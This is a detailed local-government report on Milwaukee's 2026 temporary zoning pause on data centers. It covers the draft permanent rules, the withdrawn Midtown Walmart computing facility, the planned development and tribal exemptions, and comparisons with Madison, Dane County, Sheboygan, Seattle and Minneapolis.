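When Madison's mayor proposed a moratorium in late 2025, the League of Wisconsin Municipalities knew of no similar ordinance in the state. By August 2026, at least ten Wisconsin communities had approved a moratorium, including the city of Superior, La Crosse County and several villages. Bradley and Grawien said state law prevents municipalities from banning data centers outright because they are legal businesses. The main alternative is a temporary pause followed by stricter zoning.

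Some of these communities acted before any developer arrived. Madison had no data center proposal when the mayor announced the plan, and no company had approached Sheboygan. The table shows four of the pauses. Minneapolis, in neighboring Minnesota, adopted the one with the broadest exemption.

| Place | Date | Length | Smallest facility covered | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madison | Council hearing on 13 January 2026 | 12 months, or until new rules take effect | Over 10,000 square feet | Data centers that only support another business on the site; earlier applications |
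| Dane County | About June 2026 (county board vote) | 18 months | At least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet | Cities, villages and the six towns with their own zoning |
| Sheboygan | 20 July 2026 | 12 months, with an option for six more | Over 10,000 square feet | None reported |
| Minneapolis | May 2026, with final approval on 25 June | Six months | Any size outside downtown | Downtown projects under 350,000 square feet |

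The Sheboygan details come partly from Zimmermann's *Data Center Moratorium Passes Common Council* (2026), and the Minneapolis details from MPR News' *Minneapolis data center pause heads back to City Council* (2026).

A new building the size of Data Holdings' would fall under the pauses in Madison and Sheboygan, because 46,000 square feet is more than four times their threshold. Minneapolis's downtown exemption allows projects more than seven times as large, but a site about three miles from downtown, as Data Holdings' is in Milwaukee, would probably not qualify.

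Dane County meant its moratorium to cover only hyperscale data centers. Miles said it would not affect a business that needed a much smaller data center for its own use. But the threshold of 5,000 servers is low enough to include some colocation centers. The suite that Data Holdings opened in about 2019 has room for 250 cabinets, so that suite alone would reach the threshold with 20 servers in each cabinet.

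Seattle based its threshold on electrical capacity instead. On 9 June 2026, its council voted unanimously for a one-year moratorium on data centers above 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 megawatts). Data Holdings' building would be exempt even when fully built out, at 8.6 megawatts. A capacity threshold separates ordinary colocation centers from AI campuses more directly, though Madison's planners believe Wisconsin cities cannot regulate how much electricity a data center uses.

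The Seattle Times article argues that cities do not need moratoria. A city can study data centers while still accepting applications, and can deal with particular harms through electricity rates, water standards and noise rules. The objection is reasonable where the existing rules are adequate, but weaker where the zoning code does not define a data center, as in Madison and Sheboygan. In those places, a developer could apply under the old code before the city finished its study. Habeck supported moratoria provided they had a time limit and communities used the time to prepare.

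### Minneapolis's veto and the end of its pause

Minneapolis had until 21 November 2026 to replace its pause with permanent rules. The city wanted to define data centers, limit their size and location, reduce their noise, and require operators to report their planned energy and water use. The city said it could not directly regulate cooling equipment or other building systems because Minnesota's building code controls those.

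On 12 November the Minneapolis City Council passed an ordinance by 7 votes to 6. It would have allowed new data centers only in existing buildings in two downtown zoning districts, and only if the council approved each one, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations* (2026). Members added the approval requirement that day as a compromise with those who wanted a complete ban. Aurin Chowdhury, a council member who supported it, said it would let the council consider what a data center was for, such as AI surveillance.

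Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance. He was willing to sign the version city staff had originally presented, but argued that individual votes would lead to "arbitrary rule making" and amount to a "de facto ban", according to MPR News' *Minneapolis will try again to pass data center regulations next month* (2026). With written rules, developers know in advance what the city will accept, while a council vote lets politicians respond to circumstances the rules don't cover. Milwaukee's detailed planned developments give its council a similar power over individual sites.

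On 20 November, supporters failed to get the nine votes they needed to override the veto. The council sent a new ordinance to the city's planning commission that day, and the moratorium expired on 21 November with no permanent rules in place. The commission has scheduled a public hearing for 14 December, and the council plans to vote on 17 December.

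## December 2025 to August 2026: Milwaukee drafts rules, then proposes a pause

While Madison and other Wisconsin communities were drafting their pauses, Milwaukee's zoning code still had no category for data centers. Companies had opened several small ones in the city anyway. The developer AFS Milwaukee described four of them in a filing with the city, *Deviation Narrative* (2026). Two are downtown, in districts meant for a dense mix of offices and apartments, and a third is on light industrial land 120 feet from houses. The fourth, Data Holdings, is 25 feet from the nearest house, according to the developer.

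Marina Dimitrijevic, who represents the Bay View area on the Common Council, wanted rules in place before anyone proposed a large data center. In December 2025, *Alderwoman Seeks To Regulate Data Centers in Milwaukee* (Jannene, 2025) reported that her plan would start with a "pause". But by July 2026 she was saying that she had originally meant to go straight to permanent rules and had turned to a moratorium only as a backup, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Will Pursue Data Center Moratorium*. The city's file numbers fit the December account better. The pause is file 251924 and the permanent rules are file 260142. The first two digits appear to stand for the year, so the file for a pause probably came first. She may have set the pause aside and returned to it when the rules ran late.

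In March 2026 Dimitrijevic led the council in opposing a data center plan from We Energies, the local electric utility. She argued that other customers could end up paying for new power plants (Jannene, 2026, *Council Opposes We Energies Data Center Plan*). Rates had risen by 9.2% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024, and she said increases of 6.9% and 3.3% were pending. The four increases compound to the 23% she cited on the council floor, but that figure does not show how much of the increase came from data centers.

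### The draft rules and their size tiers

The first draft of the permanent rules followed in May. By late July it had eight sponsors, a majority of the 15-member council. The sponsors included Robert Bauman, whose district includes Data Holdings, and Mark Chambers Jr., whose district includes the vacant Walmart at the Midtown Center shopping complex.

The draft created a land use called "data center" and sorted projects by floor area:

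| Floor area | Who would decide | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20,000 square feet | City staff, without a legislative hearing | Closed-loop cooling and compliance with the city's noise rules |
| 20,001 to 60,000 square feet | Board of Zoning Appeals, as a special use | An engineer's report on energy use and noise, and a statement of how the project would benefit the community |
| Above 60,000 square feet | Common Council, through a site-specific zoning change; otherwise prohibited | Public hearings, with review by the City Plan Commission before the council's vote |

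The engineer would need a Wisconsin license and would have to project both annual and peak energy demand, according to Hoodline's *Milwaukee Panel Slams the Brakes on Big Data Center Builds* (2026). Peak demand determines how much equipment the utility must have ready. The draft set no limit on either figure. If Madison's planners are right that Wisconsin cities cannot regulate electricity use, a report may be about the most Milwaukee could require.

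Supporters described the top tier as a ban, although a developer could still ask the council to rezone a site. An online petition, *Ban Large Data Centers and Regulate Smaller Ones in Milwaukee*, said the ordinance would prohibit any data center above 60,000 square feet outright. The draft treated accessory data centers differently, such as one that a manufacturer builds inside its own complex.

### From 2,400 possible sites to 600

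The May draft allowed data centers in all of Milwaukee's industrial zoning districts, which hold about 2,400 potential sites. In July, Dimitrijevic's revision, known as Substitute B, restricted data centers to land zoned Industrial Heavy, which left about 600 sites.

She made the change after talking with council members and advocacy groups and reviewing where the industrial land was. Some aldermanic districts have far more of it than others, so their residents could have ended up near a disproportionate share of the data centers. Her own district, which includes parts of the Harbor District and the city's port, ranked near the top under the May draft.

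The revision would reduce the number of possible sites but might not spread them more evenly. Suppose a district has 300 industrial sites, and 150 of them are zoned Industrial Heavy. The revision would halve the district's possible sites but raise its share of the city's total from 12.5% to 25%. The effect on fairness depends on where the heavy industrial land is, and the published totals do not break that land down by district.

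The revision would also require developers to hold three community meetings with the local council member. Subject to legal review, they would also have to follow two programs that currently apply only to developments with at least $1 million in city subsidy. One generally reserves 25% of a project's value for certified small businesses. The other generally requires that unemployed or underemployed Milwaukee residents work at least 40% of the construction hours.

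These duties are meant to address a common complaint that data centers bring little work to a neighborhood. A city has an obvious reason to attach hiring conditions to its own money, but its authority to impose them on a company that receives no city money is less clear. Dimitrijevic considered the revised ordinance about "90% there", though the City Attorney had yet to review it.

### The Midtown Walmart dispute

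As the council worked on the draft, a much smaller proposal set off the city's first real fight over a data center. The 160,000-square-foot former Walmart at 5825 W. Hope Ave. had been empty since 2016. Affordable Family Storage bought it in 2022, and a year later the City Plan Commission rejected the company's plan to fill it with storage units.

The company's 2026 plan offered the city much more. A housing developer, Gorman & Company, would build about 200 affordable apartments on the parking lot. The city would lease the front 51,000 square feet of the store for $1, for a library branch and another community use. The storage company would use the rear, and late in the negotiations it expanded the plan to include up to 19,000 square feet of computing equipment there.

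The filing called the project a "computational research facility". Urban Milwaukee's *Ald. Mark Chambers Attempts To Set Record Straight About Midtown ‘Data Center’* reported that the Department of City Development pointed out in May that the applicant had not used the term "data center". The term was still accurate, because the plans included racks of servers, a cooling system and backup generators, and the company listed Data Holdings as a similar facility.

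#### The case for the facility

Urban Milwaukee's *It’s Not a Data Center, Developer Says of Midtown Walmart Project* quoted the company's co-owner, Trent Overhue, as saying, "You'll never know that we would exist in the back of this building." The filing promised closed-loop cooling that would use less than five gallons of water a day. It estimated that a screening wall would reduce noise to between 45 and 50 decibels at nearby property lines. The top of that range equaled the city's night limit for the site, so the design would have complied. About 15 people would work there.

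The main argument was financial, as business reporter Addison Lathers explained in an interview for WUWM's *City tables decision on Midtown Center development, July deadline looms* (2026). The company planned to sell the housing land and lease the library space for a dollar each, so it needed profitable uses that did not depend on foot traffic. Lafayette Crump, the head of the Department of City Development, estimated that computing would also benefit the city by generating three to five times as much property tax per square foot as storage.

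Supporters were less convincing about electricity. Crump told the commission that the facility would use minimal power, and Lathers said it would draw about as much as the old Walmart. The developer's filing gave a maximum of 10 megawatts. That would average about 62 watts per square foot across the whole store, far more than a shop needs for lights, refrigerators and air conditioning. It also exceeds the 7 megawatts available to Data Holdings, which has about two-fifths as much floor area.

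#### The hearing and the withdrawal

Opposition grew quickly after news reports in May. The Sherman Park Community Association circulated, and later removed, an image of a huge data center campus covering the entire property. Chambers took the proposal off the commission's May agenda so residents could learn more about it, and three public information sessions followed.

When the commission finally heard the case on 29 June, 39 people testified against the project and six in favor, according to the City of Milwaukee's *City Plan Commission Meeting Minutes* (2026). Opponents expected the facility to worsen flooding, noise and traffic, strain the grid, and raise electric bills. They also said an out-of-state developer would profit at the expense of low-income residents and people of color, and offer them few jobs. They wanted a full environmental review and a 24-month moratorium on data centers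 while the city wrote its rules.

The opponents' complaint about secrecy had a firm basis. A non-disclosure agreement kept the operator's name from the public, so residents could not look up its record elsewhere. Opponents also said the developer had been inconsistent about whether the research was biomedical or for defense. Their fears about water had less basis, given the cooling design.

Many of the speakers belonged to organized groups, including the local chapters of the Party for Socialism and Liberation and the Democratic Socialists of America, so the number of speakers is a poor measure of opinion in the neighborhood. Chambers later asked the commission to give area residents' views more weight than those of activists. But neighborhood groups from Sherman Park and Metcalfe Park also testified against the project.

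City planners had recommended 12 conditions, and planning manager Tanya Fonseca told the commission that they were stricter than the draft data center rules, according to Jannene (2026), in *Midtown Walmart Redevelopment Drops ‘Data Center’ Plan*. One commissioner moved to approve the project with these conditions and several more, but nobody seconded the motion. After more than six hours on the case, the commission voted 7–0 to postpone a decision.

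The delay threatened the rest of the plan because Gorman had to start construction by 31 July or seek a costly extension of its housing tax credits. On 1 July the storage company filed a version without the computing facility, and the commission unanimously approved it on 20 July, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Midtown Walmart Redevelopment Wins Approval After Contentious Fight*. Melody McCurtis, deputy director of the neighborhood group Metcalfe Park Community Bridges, called the withdrawal "a direct result of community power" in Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service's *Computing facility pulled from Midtown Center development proposal* (2026). She is largely right, although the deadline gave opponents leverage they would not have had against a data center proposed on its own.

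#### Why the draft rules would not have applied

Urban Milwaukee reported that the draft rules would not have covered the Midtown facility because the developer had applied before the rules existed and the facility was smaller than 20,000 square feet.

Timing is the more convincing reason. A facility under 20,000 square feet would have avoided the Board of Zoning Appeals, but the draft rules still required it to be on industrial land. The Walmart site is zoned Regional Business, so a similar application for the site would probably have failed if filed after the rules took effect.

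On industrial land, however, city staff could have approved the same facility without a hearing. The draft's lowest tier would therefore have allowed a data center with more electrical capacity than Data Holdings, while a new building the size of Data Holdings' would have needed the board's approval. The draft also might not have satisfied the people who had demanded regulation, since they had just defeated a project with stricter conditions.

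### Why the sponsors added a pause

Meanwhile, the permanent rules had fallen behind schedule. The Zoning Code Technical Committee cleared the first draft on 15 June in a six-minute meeting. The City of Milwaukee's *City Plan Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026) listed a public hearing on the draft for 29 June, 15 minutes before the Midtown case, but the commission did not hold the hearing that day.

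Dimitrijevic then aimed for 20 July. The City Attorney's Office decided that the revised draft, which removed three-quarters of the possible sites to make the rules more protective, differed too much from the earlier one to go ahead without new public notice. The commission took the draft off its agenda, and Dimitrijevic did not want to bring it back during the council's August recess. The next likely hearing was on 28 September, more than two months later than planned, with a final council vote no earlier than 13 October.

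Dimitrijevic feared that a developer would apply during the gap. She told Urban Milwaukee that the market was "moving way faster than we can react and regulate". She compared data centers with vape shops, short-term rentals and shared scooters, which the city had tried to regulate only after they spread. The Midtown case gave her concern some support, because the developer had applied before the city had any data center rules.

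The City Attorney's Office advised that a pause would also have to go through the zoning process. It would need its own legal notices and a commission hearing, and the earliest date for a final vote was also 13 October. The pause therefore could not stop anyone from applying in August or September. It would help only if the permanent rules were delayed again, for example because the mayor or the commission wanted further changes.

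Dimitrijevic acknowledged that the two measures might arrive at about the same time. She said she still aimed for permanent rules but "had to have a backup plan". She told colleagues she intended the moratorium to end once the council adopted the rules.

### The sponsors' public case

On 27 July, Dimitrijevic and a cosponsor, Russell Stamper, argued for the moratorium in an Urban Milwaukee opinion article, *Why We Support a Temporary Moratorium on New Data Centers*. They presented themselves as an unlikely pair because one represents some of the city's most expensive neighborhoods and the other some of its cheapest. They wrote that they did not oppose AI but wanted residents to help write the rules before "wealthy corporations" set the terms.

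Their main example was Port Washington. They wrote that officials there had removed residents from public meetings about the data center, and that the community now faced a lawsuit over alleged noise. From this they concluded that people need a chance to ask questions before a decision becomes irreversible. This is the strongest part of the article because it holds whether or not a particular data center turns out to be harmful. Midtown supports it only partly. Residents there got a hearing and stopped the computing facility without a moratorium, but they got the hearing because the site had special zoning. A data center elsewhere might not have needed one.

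The sponsors also argued that data centers like those in Port Washington and the Racine area, which includes Mount Pleasant, use as much energy as an entire city. They wrote that every level of government should try to slow such development because the grid still relies heavily on fossil fuels. The comparison is fair for Microsoft's 450-megawatt campus, but Milwaukee had no such proposal, and the pause would also cover data centers a small fraction of that size. A pause in one city also does little for the climate if developers build in a suburb on the same grid instead.

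### The committee meeting of 28 July

The day after the article appeared, the proposed pause came before the council's Zoning, Neighborhoods and Development Committee. Dimitrijevic had expected the committee to discuss both measures, but the City of Milwaukee's *Zoning, Neighborhoods & Development Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026) listed only the pause. Dimitrijevic and Alex Brower sponsored the measure with Bauman, the committee's chair, and Stamper, its vice-chair.

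The committee put off its vote because the City Attorney was concerned about the missing public hearing. CBS 58 described the push for a pause as "now on hold", which overstated the setback, because Dimitrijevic had said four days earlier that she did not expect a vote. She told the committee, "We are not trying to stop innovation here." She wanted the meeting to show that the council was working on the issue, after months in which the public had heard little.

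The Zoning Code Technical Committee had the pause on its agenda for 10 August, during the recess. At the start of the summer, the pause had been a backup meant to protect the permanent rules. Those rules still needed more drafting and legal review, so the pause was now at least as far along as they were.

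## September and October 2026: the ordinance, the hearing and the vote

The ordinance had its first public hearing on 28 September 2026, and the Common Council adopted it on 13 October. Its official title describes "a temporary pause in the establishment and development of data centers" (City of Milwaukee, *Zoning Code Technical Committee Meeting Agenda*, 2026). The technical committee had endorsed it on 10 August, but that committee considers only whether a measure is legal, workable and properly drafted, so the public argument over whether Milwaukee needed a pause began with the hearing.

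### The applications the city must refuse

While the ordinance is in force, no city department, board, commission, agency or officer may accept or process a new application connected with establishing or developing a data center. According to Jannene, this covers requests to construct, enlarge, expand, convert or occupy one.

The words "convert" and "occupy" extend the ordinance to existing buildings. A developer can often install servers in one with little outside construction, as the storage company planned to do at Midtown. If the ordinance had covered only new buildings, a similar project could have gone ahead as interior remodeling.

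Existing data centers may keep operating. Tanya Fonseca, the city's planning manager, told the council's zoning committee that they could not expand without the necessary zoning approvals, Jannene reported. State law also protects existing uses, since a new zoning ordinance does not end a lawful use that predates it, according to *Municipal Regulation of Data Centers* (2026), a newsletter article for Wisconsin municipalities by the law firm Boardman Clark.

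The article adds that a developer can gain the right to finish a project under the old rules, typically by applying for a building permit. Anyone who applied in August or September could therefore probably have avoided the pause. Dimitrijevic had worried about this gap, but no such application became public.

The ban on expansion may not stop an operator from using more power inside an existing building. Data Holdings did this in about 2019, when it fitted out a new suite in space it already had. City staff might treat a similar suite today as developing a data center or as ordinary work inside an existing one.

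### Which buildings count as data centers

The definition depends on what a facility is "used primarily" for. It sets no minimum floor area or electrical load and does not distinguish AI from other computing. It would cover a 500-square-foot business that rents server cabinets to customers, but not a bank's 50,000-square-foot server hall if the hall supported the bank's offices on the same property.

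Mixed buildings are harder to classify. *Council Unanimously Approves Data Center Moratorium* (Jannene, 2026) reports that a Chicago developer has proposed converting several floors of a historic downtown office building into a data center with generators on the roof. If someone proposed the same in Milwaukee, the building would still be used mainly for offices, but the converted floors would be used mainly for computing. The exclusion for server rooms probably would not cover those floors, because servers rented to outside customers do not support the offices on the other floors. The pause would then apply, though the developer could argue that "facility" means the whole building.

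The definition may outlast the pause, since the ordinance adds it to a zoning code that had none. Fonseca cited the definition as a reason to pass the measure, telling the committee that the pause was "really important so we can get it defined in the code".

### When the pause ends

The pause lasts for one year after passage or until the council amends the zoning code to define and regulate data centers, whichever comes first. The ordinance itself defines data centers, but the pause does not end immediately because the council must also regulate them.

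The pause would end in March 2027 if the council adopted permanent rules then. If it adopted none by October 2027 and did not extend the pause, data centers would again fall under the old code, which had no land use category for them. Minneapolis ended up in roughly that position in November 2026, when its pause expired after the mayor's veto. Fonseca told the committee that Milwaukee was "in a good place" to finish within a year.

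### The exception for planned developments

The ordinance exempts properties governed by planned development districts. The exemption covers sites already in such a district and applications to create a new one, although the evidence for the two is different.

The wording is evidence that the exception covered existing sites. In September, Jannene described it as applying to properties "governed by" these districts, which naturally means land already zoned that way. Data Holdings' building is on such land.

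On 6 October, Fonseca confirmed that a developer could still submit a new application for a detailed planned development, the zoning written for a single site, to build a data center. Her department handles these applications, so her interpretation will decide the matter in practice unless someone challenges it in court. A strict reader could object that a site is not yet "governed by" a planned development when the developer applies, so the city should refuse the application.

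Neither kind of applicant gets automatic permission, because the council must still approve the new district or the addition.

The table applies these clauses to five possible projects.

| Project | Can the city consider it during the pause? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital builds a server room for its own records | Yes | The room supports another principal use on the property |
| A company turns an empty warehouse into a small colocation center | No | The pause covers conversions of any size |
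| A data center outside a planned development district adds a wing | No | The pause covers enlargement |
| A data center already in a planned development district asks to add a wing | Yes | The exception applies, but the council must approve the addition |
| A developer asks for a new detailed planned development for a data center | Yes | Fonseca's reading allows the application, but the council must approve it |

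The pause therefore mainly blocks projects that city staff or the Board of Zoning Appeals could have approved without a council vote. This is a substantial change for a small developer, who might otherwise have needed only a permit, but a much smaller one for a developer whose project was large or unusual enough to need council approval anyway.

A new application for the Midtown computing facility would have fallen under the pause, even though the facility was below the 20,000-square-foot threshold in the draft rules. The site was in a development incentive zone, a different kind of special zoning in which the City Plan Commission's decision is final, according to *6-Hour Showdown Over Midtown Walmart Ends In No Decision* (Jannene, 2026). Its owner would have had to seek a planned development from the council instead.

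### Why the city did not copy its vape shop moratorium

Milwaukee last adopted a zoning moratorium in 2023, by a simpler method, to stop new vape shops while officials wrote permanent rules. In June 2026, however, City Attorney Evan Goyke told the council that it could not impose a moratorium on data centers because of changes in case law. Mark Chambers Jr., the alderman for Midtown, relayed this advice at the commission's hearing on the Walmart, where several speakers asked for a moratorium.

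A month later the council was pursuing a moratorium after all. This is consistent with Goyke's advice if he was referring to the 2023 method. Urban Milwaukee reported that the court decisions had left that method open to legal challenge and that the City Attorney's Office advised using the full zoning process instead.

Neither report identified the decisions, but the general problem is familiar in Wisconsin law. Zoning ordinances have to go through certain steps, including a public hearing. If a council stops a land use without those steps, a developer can argue that the measure is in effect zoning and therefore invalid. Boardman Clark discusses a related case, *Zwiefelhofer v. Town of Cooks Valley*, in which the court found that a town's ordinance requiring licenses for mines was not zoning, even though it regulated mining heavily. That decision dates from 2012, so it is unlikely to be the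 recent change Goyke had in mind, but it shows that an ordinance's validity can depend on whether it counts as zoning.

Nearly 12 weeks passed between Dimitrijevic's announcement of the plan and the final vote. The city planned to publish legal notices on 11 and 18 September, before the commission's hearing on 28 September. Following the full process gave the city a good answer to any claim that it had skipped required steps.

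State law lets places with no zoning freeze land uses for up to two years without a public hearing while they write their first zoning ordinance. Milwaukee has long had a zoning code, so it could not use this faster route.

Lawyers at Boardman Clark also believe Wisconsin municipalities can currently use zoning to ban data centers entirely. This contradicts the Sheboygan officials who said state law rules out a ban. The firm's view carries more weight because it specializes in municipal law, but it gave that view in a newsletter, which has no legal force. If the firm is right, a temporary pause with an exception is well within a city's powers.

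### Section 66.1002 and the six-month extension

Section 66.1002 of the Wisconsin Statutes gives municipalities an express power to adopt a "development moratorium". As Boardman Clark summarizes it, the section sets these conditions:

- The municipality must have a comprehensive plan, be preparing one, or be preparing a significant amendment to one because local conditions have changed substantially.
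- It must adopt a resolution stating that the moratorium is needed to keep public facilities from running short or being overburdened, or to address a significant threat to public health or safety.
- A registered engineer or a public health professional must support that conclusion in a written report.
- The moratorium may last up to 12 months, with one extension of up to six months.

Milwaukee's pause resembles this in some ways. It lasts a year, and Fonseca told the council committee that state law would allow six more months if "absolutely necessary". The ordinance also refers to demands on energy and water infrastructure and possible effects on public health and safety, which are close to the statute's two grounds.

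But section 66.1002 probably does not govern most of the pause. The radio station WIXX reported that a "development moratorium" in state law means a ban on rezoning land or approving its subdivision. Milwaukee's pause mainly stops applications to build, enlarge or occupy data centers, and it still allows one important kind of rezoning. The city also adopted the pause as a change to the zoning code, which Boardman Clark treats as a separate tool from a moratorium under section 66.1002. Accounts of the ordinance mention no engineer's report.

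County governments have relied on the same distinction. State law does not let counties adopt development moratoria, and Dane County's lawyers at first told the board's chairman that a pause was impossible. They changed their minds after studying a pause that Manitowoc County had passed, according to Isthmus. Dane County then wrote its own pause to cover permits for hyperscale data centers.

Milwaukee's pause most likely rests on the city's general zoning power. The legal basis for the extension is less clear, because section 66.1002 provides for a single six-month extension. If the city used that section to extend the pause, opponents could demand the resolution and the engineer's report. If it relied on zoning power, the council could pass another ordinance, but only after new notices and another hearing.

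Either way, the city would have to start work on an extension before the last week of the pause. The original pause took about nine weeks to get from the technical committee to the final vote. On the same timetable, an extension adopted as a zoning change would have to reach that committee by about 10 August 2027. A full six-month extension would carry the pause into April 2028.

### The hearing: case-by-case review instead of a halt

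The City Plan Commission considered the pause for nearly two hours on 28 September and discussed its legal limits. Jannene reported that two organizations had sent letters opposing the pause, both arguing that the city could regulate data centers without stopping them.

Andrew Davis of the Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce, the region's main business group, wanted the city to move promptly to "clear, predictable and enforceable standards" through its existing public process. Davis argued this would address residents' concerns without giving up growth, jobs and the region's ability to compete for investment.

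Fonseca answered that the pause was a "stopgap", needed because the code did not define a data center. Dimitrijevic told the commission that a pause was "not us closing the book". The two sides agreed that Milwaukee needed permanent standards but disagreed about what should happen until it had them. Without a pause, a developer could apply under rules written without data centers in mind, but a pause might lead a developer who was ready to build a small facility to go to a suburb instead.

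Both risks look modest. The passages Jannene quoted from the letters identified no investor waiting to build in Milwaukee, and the sponsors had no pending application to cite once the Midtown facility was gone. Davis's argument would be stronger if the permanent rules were late again, because a one-year delay that ended without them would have the drawbacks but not the benefit.

Chris Mambu Rasch of Building Advantage, the construction group, proposed a more specific alternative: that the council make data centers a special use, so that the city could examine each project's noise, demand on the grid and fit with its neighborhood. Mambu Rasch called industrywide pauses an unnecessary barrier to "high-value, responsible development".

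Special use review would probably deal with most complaints about an individual building, but the code must first classify data centers as a special use. That requires the same kind of zoning change that had been delayed since the spring. Dimitrijevic's own draft already proposed special use review for mid-sized data centers, so the letter was a reasonable proposal for the permanent rules. It did not cover how the city should handle applications in the meantime.

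The pause also keeps some case-by-case review through the planned development exception, but this process is harder for developers because the council has more freedom to weigh political objections than the Board of Zoning Appeals, which works from set criteria. A colocation company planning 10,000 square feet would also have to pay for detailed plans and go through two public hearings, which might cost too much for a project of that size.

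Joel Roberts, a technology entrepreneur and doctoral student, made a broader case against the pause. He told the commission that data centers would bring in tax revenue and that several, including the tribe's building, already operated in the city. "We're smart. We can do this," he said.

The tribe's building supports the second point better than the first. It has operated in a residential area for 13 years, but it pays no property tax because it stands on trust land. Ryan Brooks, who manages the building, then testified in favor of the pause. The argument about tax revenue applies better to data centers on private land. The council's president, José Pérez, had separately urged planners to weigh the financial benefits along with the environmental harm.

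### The hearing: unknown effects and industrial land

Many supporters said the city did not know enough about how data centers would affect it. Melody McCurtis of Metcalfe Park Community Bridges, who had also testified against the Midtown plan, told the commission that it could not approve development "when we don't know what the impact would be". Stacy Smiter and Mabel Lamb, two other opponents of that plan, also backed the pause.

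The business and construction groups argued in their letters that a review of each project can establish its effects. This is true of some effects, such as electrical load and noise at the property line, which an engineer can estimate before anyone approves the building. Midtown's developer had supplied such figures.

A review of a single project can less easily show the combined effects of several. If a neighborhood's part of the grid could take another 20 megawatts, two 10-megawatt data centers would fit, but a third would need new equipment. A board that judged each application separately might not find a problem until the third arrived. With a citywide study, the city could set limits in advance, so McCurtis's argument is strongest on combined effects.

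McCurtis also objected that letting companies build immediately on land zoned for heavy industry would disproportionately affect Black and Brown residents because of where that land is.

A pause prevents this only temporarily. The latest draft of the permanent rules would have limited data centers to land zoned Industrial Heavy, which would have directed them toward the places McCurtis was worried about. Her testimony was therefore as much a criticism of the draft as an argument for the pause. How strong that criticism is depends on who lives near the 600 possible sites and how many of those sites would suit a data center.

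Dimitrijevic seemed to accept part of this, repeating to the council committee on 6 October that industrial land was unevenly spread across the city. She did not propose an alternative to the industrial districts, and any rule based on zoning districts will concentrate data centers somewhere. Allowing them in more districts would spread them out but put some closer to homes and shops.

Dimitrijevic herself still argued mainly that residents needed a say. She told the same committee that without action, data centers would be "basically unregulated, and there would be very little public process". That was less true of sites with special zoning, as Midtown had shown.

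### Bauman's objection to one category

At the council committee's meeting on 6 October, Robert Bauman, the committee's chair, complained that the city had been "roping all data centers into one bucket", even though he had cosponsored the pause. He gave Data Holdings as an example, saying that owner-occupied homes stood 20 feet away and nobody had ever complained. He believed that the public's opposition was really to AI facilities on large rural sites.

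The absence of complaints over 13 years is useful evidence about noise, because neighbors bothered by noise tend to call their alderman. It is little evidence about electricity, because neighbors wouldn't notice the building's effect on the grid. The claim that there were no complaints is also Bauman's own, and other small data centers may have louder equipment or worse sites.

Fonseca replied that planners were examining how noise and air quality might help distinguish between data centers. Those criteria would address Bauman's concern more directly than floor area does. For example, a rule could limit noise at the property line and the number of diesel generators, and allow any data center that met both limits, regardless of its size.

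Fonseca had also said, according to Jannene, that she did not expect hyperscale campuses in Milwaukee because the city has so little land for them. That strengthens Bauman's point. If Fonseca is right, the pause will almost entirely affect smaller projects rather than the campuses that turned the public against data centers.

There is still reason to cover small data centers, because they are the kind developers might actually propose in Milwaukee and the city had no rules for them either. A pause limited to hyperscale campuses would have been easier to defend to the industry, but it might have affected nobody, and it would not have stopped another project like Midtown.

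### The exemption for the tribe

An earlier amendment listed under Bauman's name would have protected Data Holdings much more directly. It was pending in the council's file by 17 September and would have exempted the Forest County Potawatomi Community from the pause. The exemption would have covered data centers on tribal land anywhere in the city, Jannene reported. The tribe did not immediately respond to Jannene's request for comment.

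On 30 September, two days after the commission's hearing, Jannene reported that the amendment was no longer in the file. By 6 October it was also gone from the city's online legislative records, and the council committee did not consider it at that day's meeting. Bauman instead used the meeting to make his general argument about small data centers.

For the existing building, the amendment would have added little, because the ordinance already exempted sites in planned development districts.

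The difference would have been greater on land outside any planned development district. There, the tribe could have applied to build a data center on tribal land, while every other owner had to wait or ask the council for a new district. If the site's ordinary zoning had allowed the project, city staff might have approved it without a council vote.

The city may also have little authority over the tribe's data center. The center stands on land that the US government holds in trust for the tribe, as WPR's *Forest County Potawatomi Open Computer Data Center* noted when it opened, and cities generally have little power to zone such land. The tribe has still gone through Milwaukee's zoning process for this campus, including for the solar panels in 2020. An express exemption could have avoided an argument over whether the moratorium applied to the tribe.

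Nobody publicly explained why the amendment disappeared. Bauman or the tribe may have concluded that the existing exception was enough. It would also have been awkward to defend an exemption for a single owner, one that Jannene's September headline called "influential", at a hearing full of people who distrusted data center developers. Focal News' *Forest County Potawatomi Plans 25% Data Center Expansion in Milwaukee* (2026) reported that the tribe relied on the site's existing zoning when it sought to expand in November, which fits the first explanation.

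It is also unknown who asked for the amendment. Bauman represents the area and thought well of the data center, so he could have proposed it without the tribe asking. The amendment shows that someone at City Hall had considered the pause's effect on Data Holdings before Brooks testified, but not that the company sought special treatment.

### Three unanimous votes

No member of any of the three bodies voted against the pause.

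| Date | Body | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September | City Plan Commission | Unanimous | Recommended the pause |
| 6 October | Zoning, Neighborhoods and Development Committee | Unanimous | Sent it to the full council |
| 13 October | Common Council | 13–0 | Adopted it |

Miston (2026), in *Milwaukee City Plan Commission approves data center moratorium*, also reported that the commission's endorsement covered both building and enlarging data centers. At the council committee, Peter Burgelis and DiAndre Jackson asked to join as cosponsors, bringing the number of sponsors to seven. All seven had also sponsored the permanent rules. Chambers, who had supported the Midtown project, was the only sponsor of those rules who had not joined in sponsoring the moratorium, but he voted for it on 13 October.

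Bauman and JoCasta Zamarripa had excused absences from the final vote. Bauman had cosponsored the measure, and his committee had endorsed it without opposition a week earlier, so his absence is not evidence that he had turned against it. The 13 votes exceeded the ten that would have been needed under the two-thirds rule for changes that reduce what owners may build.

The sponsors described the ordinance differently. Dimitrijevic spoke of finding "the right regulatory rules" and thanked David Gelting, a researcher at the Legislative Reference Bureau, for hours of work. Alex Brower thanked the socialist groups that had taken part in the debate, Jannene reported, and presented the vote as a warning to "tech barons" and part of a "revolt against AI". The text supports Dimitrijevic's description better, since its definition does not mention AI and it leaves a route open for new projects. A politician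 could vote for the pause, or a company could endorse it, without sharing Brower's reasons.

Mayor Cavalier Johnson supported the pause, so a veto was unlikely. City planners reported the administration's support at the September hearing, and a spokesperson confirmed it on the day of the final vote.

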